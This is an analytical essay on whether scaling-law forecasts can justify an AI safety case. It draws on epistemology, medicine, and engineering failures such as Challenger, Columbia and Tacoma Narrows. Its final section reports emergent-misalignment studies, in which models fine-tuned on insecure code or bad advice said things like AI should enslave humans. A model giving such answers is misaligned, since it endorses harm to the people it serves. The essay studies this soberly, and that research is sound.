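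B's safety case fails to meet the standard for a more basic reason. The developer plans to test B after training, and a case written before training can't be indefeasible if those tests might overturn it. The board could still approve the run on a narrower claim, such as that training B inside a sealed environment is acceptable until the first tests. Rushby similarly suggests that engineers who can't predict a strong property of a system may be able to predict a weaker one. Even if no AI developer can reach indefeasibility, searching for defeaters would show the board which claims it shouldn't accept yet.

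### Does a regulator need knowledge at all?

Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning. You have overwhelming reason to think it will lose, but many philosophers deny that you know it will until you hear the result. Yet you can know it lost by reading the winning number in a newspaper, even if the paper misprints one result in a hundred thousand, which makes a misprint a hundred times more likely than your ticket winning. This lottery problem suggests that knowledge depends on more than high probability.

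Pritchard's explanation is that little would have to change for you to win, since only a few balls need to fall differently. He contrasts the ticket with a bet, at similar odds, that he will win the Olympic 100 metres, which would require a great deal to change. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes that his approach has any advantage over one based on probability.

A regulator could reply that the debate is beside the point. Aviation authorities don't claim to know that a particular flight will land safely. They want a low enough bound on the risk, and a bound can be correct even if the unlikely accident happens. Rushby gives an example from nuclear power, where early regulators seem to have assumed that a protection system contained faults and required tests showing fewer than one failure in a thousand demands. He points out that if they had been 90% confident that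 the system had no faults, a tested rate of one in a hundred would have given the same bound, because a 10% chance of faults multiplied by a 1% failure rate is one in a thousand.

This reply is right about what regulators need, but it doesn't justify B's safety case. You can know that a lottery ticket has a one in ten million chance of winning because you know how the lottery works, but B's developer doesn't know how often curves like this one bend. If the developer tells the board that B has at most a 1% chance of being dangerous, the board has to ask where the 1% came from, because even a correct bound can be a lucky guess. Claiming that the risk is below 1% is more realistic than claiming that B is safe, but the developer needs grounds for either claim.

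Courts are more reluctant to act on probabilities alone. Vandenburgh discusses a hypothetical case in which one company runs 80% of a city's buses and an unidentified bus causes a crash. The company is probably responsible, but it seems wrong to hold it liable on that figure alone. A regulator can limit a risk before anyone knows what will happen, whereas blaming someone afterwards seems to require knowledge of what they did.

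### Is a lucky developer less to blame?

Two developers could each deploy a model on the same weak safety case as B's, unable to tell from five test scores whether the model's rare skill grows with an exponent of 1.3 or 1.6. If the first model's exponent is 1.3 and the second's is 1.6, the first might cause no harm while someone uses the second to cause serious harm.

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, we blame him much more than an equally careless driver who doesn't encounter a child. Yet we also tend to believe people are to blame only for what they can control, and neither driver controls where children run. Nagel thought both judgements were deeply rooted and did not claim to reconcile them.

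One reason to blame the second driver more is that the accident exposes carelessness we would otherwise not have noticed. This reason is much weaker for the two developers, because each wrote down its argument before deployment. Anyone who reads both safety cases can see that the developers took the same risk on the same evidence, so they are equally to blame for the decision. The second developer still owes more, because it has victims to compensate. Williams would add that it has more to regret. He observed that even a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel differently from a bystander, and that we would think less of him if he didn't.

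Williams also gives the lucky developer its best defence. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify this choice, and that nobody can know beforehand whether the painter will succeed. A developer might say that B's harmless record justifies the decision to train it. But Williams accepts that even a successful painter might have no justification to offer the family he left. The people B put at risk could likewise say that its developer has no justification to offer them, because the good result did not depend on any care the developer took on their behalf.

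## Can a method justify belief when nobody knows why it works?

A developer accused of being lucky could answer that people often have good reason to rely on unexplained methods. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for over fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. B's developer might argue that if a good record is enough for a drug, the good record of scaling laws should be enough for claim 2c, that the power law still holds at ten times A's compute.

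### Justification without explanation

This argument has a respectable basis in reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) reaches this view by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. The process needn't be perfect, and the believer needn't be able to explain it or even know that it is reliable. Someone who has forgotten their excellent evidence for a fact may still be justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), much of the view's appeal is that it explains justification without presupposing it.

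Goldman adds a condition for processes that start from other beliefs. Reasoning can't be expected to yield truth from false premises, so he requires only that it mostly yields true conclusions from true premises, and that the premises are themselves justified. B's forecast starts from five test scores, so the developer still has to show that the scores are accurate. Reliabilism can help justify only the step from the scores to the forecast.

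A safety case needs more than Goldman's theory requires. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the relevant divide in philosophy. Internalists think that we must be able to state our reasons for a belief, whereas externalists like Goldman accept that a reliable process can justify a belief even if we can't explain the process. On the externalist view, the board's belief in claim 2c could be justified even if nobody could tell that it was. But the board needs evidence that the developer's method is reliable before it can approve a training run.

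Durán and Formanek (2019), in *Grounds for trust*, tried to supply such evidence for computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for a person to follow. They call their view computational reliabilism, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, list its four safeguards:

- formal checks and tests against benchmarks;
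- tests under varied conditions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgement of relevant experts.

According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a method that does well on these gives its users reason to act on its results, though a defeater could remove that reason.

B's developer could meet several of these demands without much trouble. Engineers can check the fitting code, repeat the fit with one model left out, and ask specialists in scaling laws to review it. These checks would show that the developer fitted the curve competently, but the board would have to look mainly at past uses of such curves for evidence that they continue.

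Grote and colleagues object that a history of use and the trust of experts help justify relying on a method only in a field with settled standards, and that machine learning often disrupts the standards of the fields it enters. Li and colleagues found that forecasting from scaling laws also lacks settled standards.

### A record of what, exactly?

To calculate a success rate, we need a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists have no principled way to choose one. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. Her belief that it is a maple comes from vision, but also from identifying trees, judging by leaf shape, and classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since the window is solid. These processes have very different success rates. The last usually fails, because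 most solid obstructions aren't transparent.

Suppose B's developer has kept a log of past forecasts, with these invented results:

| Kind of forecast | Checked | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves fitted to language models | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Curves extrapolated tenfold | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Curves used to rule out a dangerous capability | 3 | 3 | 100% |

B's forecast belongs to all three classes. The broadest class has an impressive success rate, but most of its entries might be short extrapolations of loss. Forecasts about dangerous capabilities are the most relevant, but there are only three. A method that is wrong 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of being right three times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that a method is right at least 95% of the time, the developer would need 59 successes in a row.

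Narrowing the class further makes the problem worse. "Forecasts for B from these five scores" has only one member, so its success rate will be either 0% or 100%, and nobody can find out which before training B. Goldman recognised this problem. He observed that we ordinarily define processes broadly, and tentatively suggested that a process should accept beliefs about any subject as inputs. Without that restriction, if the Pope were infallible, "believing whatever the Pope asserts" would be a perfectly reliable process, though Goldman thinks the resulting beliefs would not be justified.

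Applied to B, this suggestion would favour the developer, because it rules out a special class for dangerous capabilities. But Conee and Feldman point out that broad classes mix beliefs with very different support. For example, most people can identify a nearby giraffe but easily mistake a crocodile for an alligator, though both judgements classify an animal by sight. Similarly, forecasts of loss may be reliable, while forecasts of dangerous capabilities may often be wrong.

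A reliabilist also can't define the relevant class as "beliefs based on adequate evidence". That class would be reliable, but Conee and Feldman object that this definition merely restates a rival theory, on which evidence alone justifies belief. A developer that describes its method as "careful extrapolation from sufficient data" makes the same mistake, since the board wants to know whether the data are sufficient. Conee and Feldman judge the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak".

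PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists replies by James Beebe and Juan Comesaña, who disagree. Beebe would narrow a class until no further division changes the success rate. This is sensible, but the developer would need many more than three forecasts about dangerous capabilities to learn whether such forecasts fail more often than others. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives some reason to expect differences, since it describes the variety of scaling behaviours as a major obstacle to extrapolation. Comesaña would define the class by the belief and the evidence for it. For B, that class again has only one member, so its reliability would depend on what would have happened in similar cases, which a theory of scaling should predict.

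A board doesn't need to solve the problem for every belief. It can ask for the success rate in several classes and refuse to rely on the highest one. But it can't treat "scaling laws have a good record" as a reason to believe claim 2c until someone specifies which forecasts the record includes.

### Which patterns can we extend?

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that a pattern's perfect record isn't enough to justify extending it. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second statement implies that all the other emeralds are blue.

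The same puzzle arises for B. All the scores so far fit a power law, but they also fit a curve that follows that power law up to A's compute and is steeper above it. More tests at or below A's scale could never distinguish the two. Scorzato (2024) makes the general point in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that, for any prediction, infinitely many models fit all the existing data and also yield that prediction.

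Goodman's solution was that we may extend a pattern if its terms are "entrenched", meaning people have often used them in predictions. "Green" is entrenched and "grue" isn't. This helps B's developer a little, because researchers have long used power laws for language models. Statisticians often use another familiar curve, the S-shaped logistic, for success rates. It fits the five scores to within about a tenth of a percentage point and gives 22% for B, close to the power law's 24%.

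However, the earlier formula with a common and a rare source of success gives B 41%, and it isn't as artificial as "grue", because it is a sum of two power laws and researchers routinely fit such sums to loss. Entrenchment also reflects only our habits of prediction, which may be wrong for a new subject. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose a new formula in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* and claim that it extrapolates considerably better than existing ones across a varied set of tasks. If they are right, researchers have been using the wrong formulas out of habit.

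One response is to consider many curves and report the spread of their forecasts. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises earlier methods for producing a single number, which it considers too risky a basis for important decisions. Its method starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for different curve shapes, and updates it as scores come in. This is an improvement, but Scorzato notes that the choice of prior is largely arbitrary and that its influence fades reliably only with plenty of data. With five scores, the reported spread would depend heavily on which bends the developer thought plausible beforehand.

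### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that no general rule can determine which patterns we may extend. Andrews (2025) explains Norton's "material theory of induction" in *The Immortal Science of ML*: each inference is justified by facts about its particular subject. Norton compares two arguments of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. The bismuth argument is strong because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while the wax argument is weak because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

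A success rate on proxy tasks looks more like wax than like an element. A red team chose the tasks, which may depend on different skills that improve at different rates. To justify claim 2c, the developer would need a fact comparable to the uniformity of elements. Steady growth in many small skills might be such a fact, but the developer hasn't shown that it occurs.

Critics of Norton worry about a regress, because the local fact also rests on induction, which needs further facts to license it. Norton thinks facts from different parts of science can support one another without a single foundation. A safety board can mostly ignore this dispute. Chemists have tested the uniformity of elements in many ways besides melting bismuth, so it is much better established than the conclusion it supports. Claim 2c has little support apart from the five scores and an analogy with loss.

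Andrews cites a mathematical result that fits Norton's view. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible environments, weighted equally. A method that works must therefore suit some regularity in its environment, even if nobody has identified it. If that regularity changes, the method's past success is no longer a guide to how well it will work.

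### A test that could have gone badly

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the test was severe, meaning that the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false.

The fit to B's five scores is not a severe test of claim 2c. Suppose the developer gave each model 1,000 tasks and used a standard statistical test of fit, set to reject a true power law 5% of the time. If the two-source formula were correct and B were on course for 41%, the same test would reject the power law only about 6% of the time, so a good fit was almost as likely with a dangerous B as with a harmless one.

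The developer could rehearse the forecast by hiding A's score and predicting it from the three smallest models, a tenfold extrapolation. The power law could pass this test even if the two-source formula were correct, because it would predict about 11% for A against a true rate of 12%, and the sampling error on A's score is about one percentage point. A successful rehearsal would therefore be evidence against a sudden jump between those models and A, but only very weak evidence against a slow bend that becomes steep later.

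A test at twice A's compute could not reliably distinguish the two formulas, which predict 15% and 16% there. At five times A's compute, they predict 19% and 25%, a gap of almost five times the sampling error. If the result there matched the power law's prediction, it would support the power law over this rival.

Severity also explains why a perfect record can be very weak evidence. If none of the three models in the developer's log was dangerous, someone who wrote "not dangerous" every time without fitting a curve would also have scored 100%. When dangerous models are rare, a method can be right in nearly all its forecasts and still miss the dangerous ones. The board would want to know how often the method detects a dangerous model, and a log without any dangerous models provides no evidence of that.

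Mayo's approach has a practical limit because it requires knowing what a test would probably show if the claim were false. We can calculate this for the two-source formula because we have written it down, but we can't for a bend of unknown size in an unknown place. Severe tests can therefore rule out particular rivals to the power law without establishing the power law itself.

### Do doctors need to know the mechanism?

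Philosophers of medicine have argued about a similar question. In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them. A difference in outcomes between two groups of patients may come from something else that distinguishes the groups, such as age. Evidence of a mechanism alone isn't enough either, because other processes in the body may cancel out its effect.

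Critics reply that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments on trial results alone, and that plausible mechanisms have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that it did not. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than the control group.

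Defenders of the thesis answer that researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists, but don't need to describe it fully. A large randomised trial can itself provide such evidence by making other explanations unlikely. This makes the thesis easier to defend but much less demanding, since aspirin would have met its standard long before anyone knew how it worked.

The critics are persuasive about whether a treatment works in patients like those in a trial. Knowing the mechanism matters more when doctors want to go beyond the trial. For example, the liver turns a small part of each dose of paracetamol into a toxic substance, which it neutralises with another substance that is in limited supply. Patients taking ordinary doses are unharmed, but a large overdose exhausts the supply and can destroy the liver. No number of results from ordinary doses would reveal where that limit lies. B's board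 faces this kind of question because it wants to know what happens at ten times the compute.

The mastectomy example also illustrates a risk in seeking a theory of scaling. A plausible explanation of why success follows a power law could make the board overconfident if nobody has tested it independently.

### Why a new model is not a tested drug

Drug regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works, largely because of how trials are designed. Researchers recruit people with the disease and randomly assign them to the drug or a comparison treatment. If the drug passes, later patients get the same substance that was tested. Those patients may be older or have more illnesses than the trial participants, and doctors often have to guess how much this matters.

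A model with fixed weights and a narrow use can be tested in a somewhat similar way. Grote and colleagues describe randomised trials as the ideal way to find out whether a diagnostic model helps doctors make better decisions, but they warn that such trials raise methodological problems that drug trials don't. General-purpose models are even harder to test because their uses are open-ended.

B isn't finished, and its developer wants approval for it after testing five other products. A closer medical comparison would be a company predicting that its next drug will pass because its earlier, weaker drugs did. Such predictions are often wrong even when researchers have a theory and earlier tests of the same drug. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and about half of those that reach phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there. Many fail because they don't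 work rather than because they cause harm, so these rates don't estimate B's risk, but they show why regulators insist on the trial. Medicine therefore offers a precedent for accepting a product that nobody can explain only when that product has itself been well tested.

The developer could reply that training B is more like making a drug than giving it to patients, and that companies are allowed to make a drug before testing it. This is the best use of the analogy, but it supports only the narrower claim about training B in a sealed environment. Even then, a capable AI agent can act during training and testing, whereas a drug does nothing until someone takes it.

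### What philosophers of machine learning conclude

Philosophers who write about machine learning mostly ask when scientists may trust the outputs of a trained model. Their conclusions apply at least as strongly to claims about a model that doesn't exist yet, because nobody can check its outputs.

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that "brute induction", meaning a good record alone, can't justify trusting a method when nobody knows why it works. The record of deep learning as a whole doesn't help, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Forecasts from scaling laws have the same problem if laboratories publish their successes but not their failures. Scorzato suspects that this kind of bias is especially strong in machine learning, where researchers learn less from a failed model than they usually do from a failed experiment.

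Duede also doesn't think a single model's test record is enough to justify relying on it. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, and rare events are often more common in the real world than a test set suggests. Because the networks are opaque, scientists can't inspect them to see which will generalise. Duede still thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers have yet to explain how, since our reasons for trusting instruments or human experts don't apply to it.

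Computational reliabilists would say that he asks for too much transparency. If developers test a model on data that represent its intended use and add suitable safeguards, users may trust it without knowing how it works. This is a good answer for a tool with a stable purpose, but it doesn't help B's developer, who has no data from B's scale and so can't show that the existing data represent it. Grote and colleagues survey both sides and find that neither the technical tools nor the concepts can yet provide clean guarantees of reliability.

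Andrews argues that machine learning relies on theoretical assumptions, which researchers make when they formulate a problem, choose data and design a model, whether or not they acknowledge them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of the field's great successes, and it draws on biological knowledge. Its inputs include comparisons between related proteins, because parts that vary together across species may be in contact. B's developer also made theoretical choices when it treated compute as the quantity that matters and averaged different tasks into one score. A reviewer could challenge these choices more easily if the safety case stated them.

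Scorzato goes furthest and argues that successful predictions alone never justify trust in a model, because we also rely on assumptions that the data can't fully test. He accepts that this is also true of traditional science. Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. But scientists can usually specify where a theory applies in terms of things they can measure, and developers of neural networks can rarely do that for their models.

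Scorzato doesn't always demand a full theory, though. Scientists often use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate a quantity by taking a long series of random steps. In many applications nobody has proved that the estimate will settle on a definite answer. Users have developed working rules and diagnostics that show fairly accurately when it has settled, and he accepts such rules if they are accurate in practice. Researchers have found no comparably simple rules for neural networks, whose results can depend on small details of training. For claim 2c, the equivalent would be a diagnostic that had repeatedly detected an approaching bend in curves like B's before the next model was trained, but B's developer has only the fit.

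## What has happened when engineers relied on rules they could not explain?

Engineers have often extended a fitted curve or a design rule beyond the cases that support it, as B's developer wants to do. Two of the best-documented examples each ended with the loss of a Space Shuttle and its crew. We can't estimate how often unexplained rules fail from disasters like these, because investigators rarely write long reports about rules that held. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own case studies. But the records show where the reasoning went wrong, and we can compare them with a success in civil aviation.

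### Challenger and the safety factor of three

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters to keep hot gas from escaping. The design did not allow for any erosion of the rings, but after several flights engineers found that gas had eroded them or blown past them. On 28 January 1986 a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

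In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how NASA had judged the risk. On an earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman thought this misused the term "safety factor". Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for hidden flaws or unusually heavy traffic. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-ring erosion also varied between flights for reasons nobody understood, so it could well be three times deeper on the next.

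NASA had a mathematical model of the erosion. It first used reasonable physics to calculate the heat that a jet of gas would deliver to the ring. To estimate how much rubber that heat would remove, the modellers plotted data for a similar material on logarithmic axes, saw a roughly straight line, and concluded that erosion grew as the 0.58 power of heat. They adjusted other numbers until the model matched the erosion they had seen.

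Some data points were a factor of two above or below the fitted curve, so where the curve predicted erosion of a third of the radius, the actual erosion could be two-thirds. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the joint's putty, which nobody could predict. A ring could also leak without eroding all the way through, so the depth of erosion did not fully measure the danger.

B's power law fits its data much better than NASA's did, so the complaint about scatter doesn't apply to it. But its exponent of 0.30, like NASA's 0.58, is the slope of a line fitted to data points, with no explanation of when the line stops being straight.

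The launch was also an extrapolation in temperature. According to the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, the temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Rings had shown damage or soot on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every launch below that. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the night before, and managers overruled them. Barkett and colleagues write that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so people who wanted to wait had to show the launch was unsafe.

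Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for the main engines too. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for all such blades at 1,375 seconds. Anyone who objected that this dropped the factor of two was told that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, so the limit could have been 1,900 seconds even with the factor of two. But two other turbines that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. Finally, officials stopped treating a crack as a failure and counted only complete fractures. By that definition, no engine had ever failed.

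Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Part of the gap came from a dispute over which rockets were comparable to the shuttle. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, but NASA officials dismissed the figure because those rockets carried no crew. The shuttle programme eventually lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

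### Columbia and a block of foam

On 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven. While Columbia was still in orbit, a team of NASA and contractor engineers had tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing.

During the space shuttle Columbia's final flight, engineers used an equation called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the largest piece of foam in Crater's test data had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger. For a later impact test, investigators used a block measuring 19 by 11.5 by 5.5 inches (Los Angeles Times, 2003), or about 1,200 cubic inches. During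 the flight, the engineers had thought the piece that hit Columbia was even bigger, at 1,920 cubic inches.

Crater predicted that the foam would cut deeper than the tiles were thick. The team discounted this result for two reasons. Crater did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which would resist the foam better than the fragile material above it. It had also overestimated the depth of damage in tests with small projectiles. The first reason at least refers to a mechanism, though nobody had worked out how much difference the layer would make. The second relies on the assumption that Crater would also overestimate the damage from debris hundreds of times larger. The title of a slide presenting the analysis cited evidence of "conservatism", and the statement that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" appeared only near the bottom.

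The wing's leading edge was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, for which the team used an equation calibrated with ice. The equation predicted that debris would go through a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees. Since foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that the panels would withstand foam at angles up to 21 degrees.

Investigators tested this in July 2003 by firing foam at a leading-edge panel. Warwick reported in Flight International that 0.76 kg of foam, travelling at 237 metres per second, made a hole about 40 cm square. The result surprised the testers, because an earlier shot had only cracked a panel. The Board found NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, inadequate. According to its findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, NASA had also extrapolated when it certified the shuttle's bolt catchers, relying on an analysis of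 similar but not identical ones. When the Board had a few of the shuttle's catchers tested, they lacked the required safety margin.

Crater's output had been a warning, but its users could explain it away because nobody knew what it meant so far outside the model's data. The same could happen with a scaling law. If the power law had predicted 45% for B, above the danger threshold, the developer could have argued that the true figure would be lower because success rates flatten as they approach 100%.

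### Bridges that outgrew their rules

The shuttle was a new kind of machine, but bridge builders have also been failed by rules that had worked for decades. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* summarises a 1977 study by Sibly and Walker of 143 structural accidents. They concluded that in several famous collapses, the engineers had provided all the strength that accepted practice required. In early bridges of each type, some factor had mattered little to strength or stability. As designers built larger bridges, that factor became decisive, and the bridge behaved in a way that the rules did not cover.

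The clearest example is the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour. In the 19th century John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that the wind had destroyed, and he stiffened his own with trusses and diagonal cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers had largely stopped worrying about wind, and they gradually left the stiffening out. The deck at Tacoma Narrows was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. Several slightly less slender bridges had begun to move in the wind before the collapse.

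The formula with a common and a rare source of success describes the same process for B. The rare source accounts for one of A's 12 percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook it, but at ten times the compute it accounts for 20 of B's 41.

The Dee Bridge, an iron railway bridge in Britain, opened in 1846 and collapsed the next year. Henry Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) cites a historian's view that the government inspector disliked the design but approved it largely because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

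Not all the collapses fit the pattern well. The Tay Bridge fell in 1879, but Petroski notes that none of its spans was longer than engineers of the time were used to. Its designer had greatly underestimated the wind, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge badly built and badly maintained. Sibly and Walker's suggestion that designers forget a rule's limits over a generation also doesn't explain the steel box-girder bridges that collapsed during construction in 1970. Firth's *Learning from history* describes such bridges as a relatively new technology that spread quickly during the 1960s.

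The collapses came about 30 years apart, and Petroski used this interval to predict another major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge. None occurred, although many cable-stayed bridges vibrated and needed dampers. He instead counts two footbridges in Paris and London that swayed so much that the authorities closed them within days of opening. Designers had ignored the small sideways push of each footstep. As the decks began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made the decks move more. The footbridges support the claim about neglected factors, but five or six events are far too few to establish a cycle. The prediction is also hard to refute if a swaying footbridge counts as a major bridge failure.

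### Near misses that feel like successes

Warnings came before most of these failures, and people took comfort because nothing worse had happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether this is a general tendency. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure, or a near miss that avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

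In further experiments, participants chose how to operate a simulated Mars rover. Everyone saw data on the chance of failure, and one group also read about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley found that near misses made the danger feel smaller without necessarily lowering people's estimate of its probability. Stating the probability of harm in a safety case may therefore not protect a board from this effect, because its members could accept the number and still feel reassured by past near misses.

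People don't always respond this way. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion* (Shum and Xin, 2022) used phone-app records to compare how motorists drove before and after near-miss accidents. Afterwards, they cut their driving distance by about 13 km and their use of highways by 43%. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) offers an explanation, which is that people become more careful when a near miss looks like a disaster that almost happened, and less careful when it looks like one that didn't happen.

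Shuttle engineers found an eroded O-ring during an inspection after a safe landing, when it was easy to see it as a ring that had held rather than as a near miss. Foam strikes were similar. Photographs showed foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had suitable images, and the agency came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting in the same direction, since each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next. Competition between laboratories does create pressure like NASA's. But much of the paper's evidence comes from outside the companies, such as public statements by safety researchers who resigned. This evidence makes drift plausible but doesn't document it as the Rogers Commission could with NASA's internal records.

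### How airliners became reliable

Airliners are the best counterexample to this pessimism. John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that neither tests nor models can establish the reliability we demand of the most dangerous technologies, because errors can hide in the assumptions behind them. Yet jetliners do achieve it. He thinks this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, keep them in service for a very long time, and learn from what goes wrong.

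Downer illustrates this process in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) with Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an old Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. The designers had expected the fuselage to confine any tear to a small area, but they hadn't foreseen that many tiny cracks around the rivets could join up. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a reasonable technical belief turns out to be false. Following the rules more carefully could not have removed the error, but investigators found it, and the industry changed how it inspects ageing aircraft. The lesson also applied to other airliners with similar fuselages.

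Frontier AI meets few of the conditions that made this possible:

| Condition | Airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | The same basic layout lasts for decades | Partly: architectures change slowly, but developers train new weights within months |
| Small changes | New types reuse proven parts and methods | No: compute may grow tenfold, and nobody can reliably tell which changes are small |
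| Long service | Similar aircraft fly tens of millions of hours a year | Partly: use is enormous, but each model serves only briefly |
| Investigated failures | Independent agencies publish detailed findings | Partly: developers publish some reports, but there is no comparable agency |

The best argument in AI's favor is how much its models are used. Columbia's last flight was only the shuttle program's 113th, about as many flights as a busy short-haul airliner makes in a month. In 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that rockets of every design still failed 2–5% of the time. By contrast, a popular AI model can handle more conversations in a day than a shuttle fleet could make flights in centuries, and its developer can find common faults quickly. How much confidence such a record supports is a statistical question, but the record applies only to that model.

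Exceptions in aviation show how much depends on the changes actually being small. Concorde, which differed greatly from other airliners and flew in small numbers, carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident, but a single crash in 2000 gave it one of the worst accident rates of any airliner. The Boeing 737 MAX was officially a variant of an aircraft with five decades of service, but that record contained almost no information about its MCAS software, which contributed to two crashes. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing gradually gave the software more authority and judged each change acceptable.

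The slow method can also lapse. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls it ominous that a simple, preventable manufacturing or maintenance error could endanger a flight.

Even if AI developers slowed down and met all four conditions, they would face a difficulty that airlines don't. The aviation industry learned from hundreds of accidents, each of which killed a limited number of people. Learning from accidents is reasonable for AI faults like bad medical summaries or broken code. But for the gravest harms that safety cases are meant to rule out, even one accident may do too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.

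### How small is a small change to a model?

The number of training examples is a poor guide to how much a change to a neural network will matter. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. This dataset was tiny compared with a large model's original training data, and all of it was about programming.

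The team then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. So the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter, since the flawed code alone was not enough to cause the effect.

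Many developers would have expected narrow training to have mostly narrow effects, and experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected. Turner, Soligo and colleagues later reproduced it in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in some models up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

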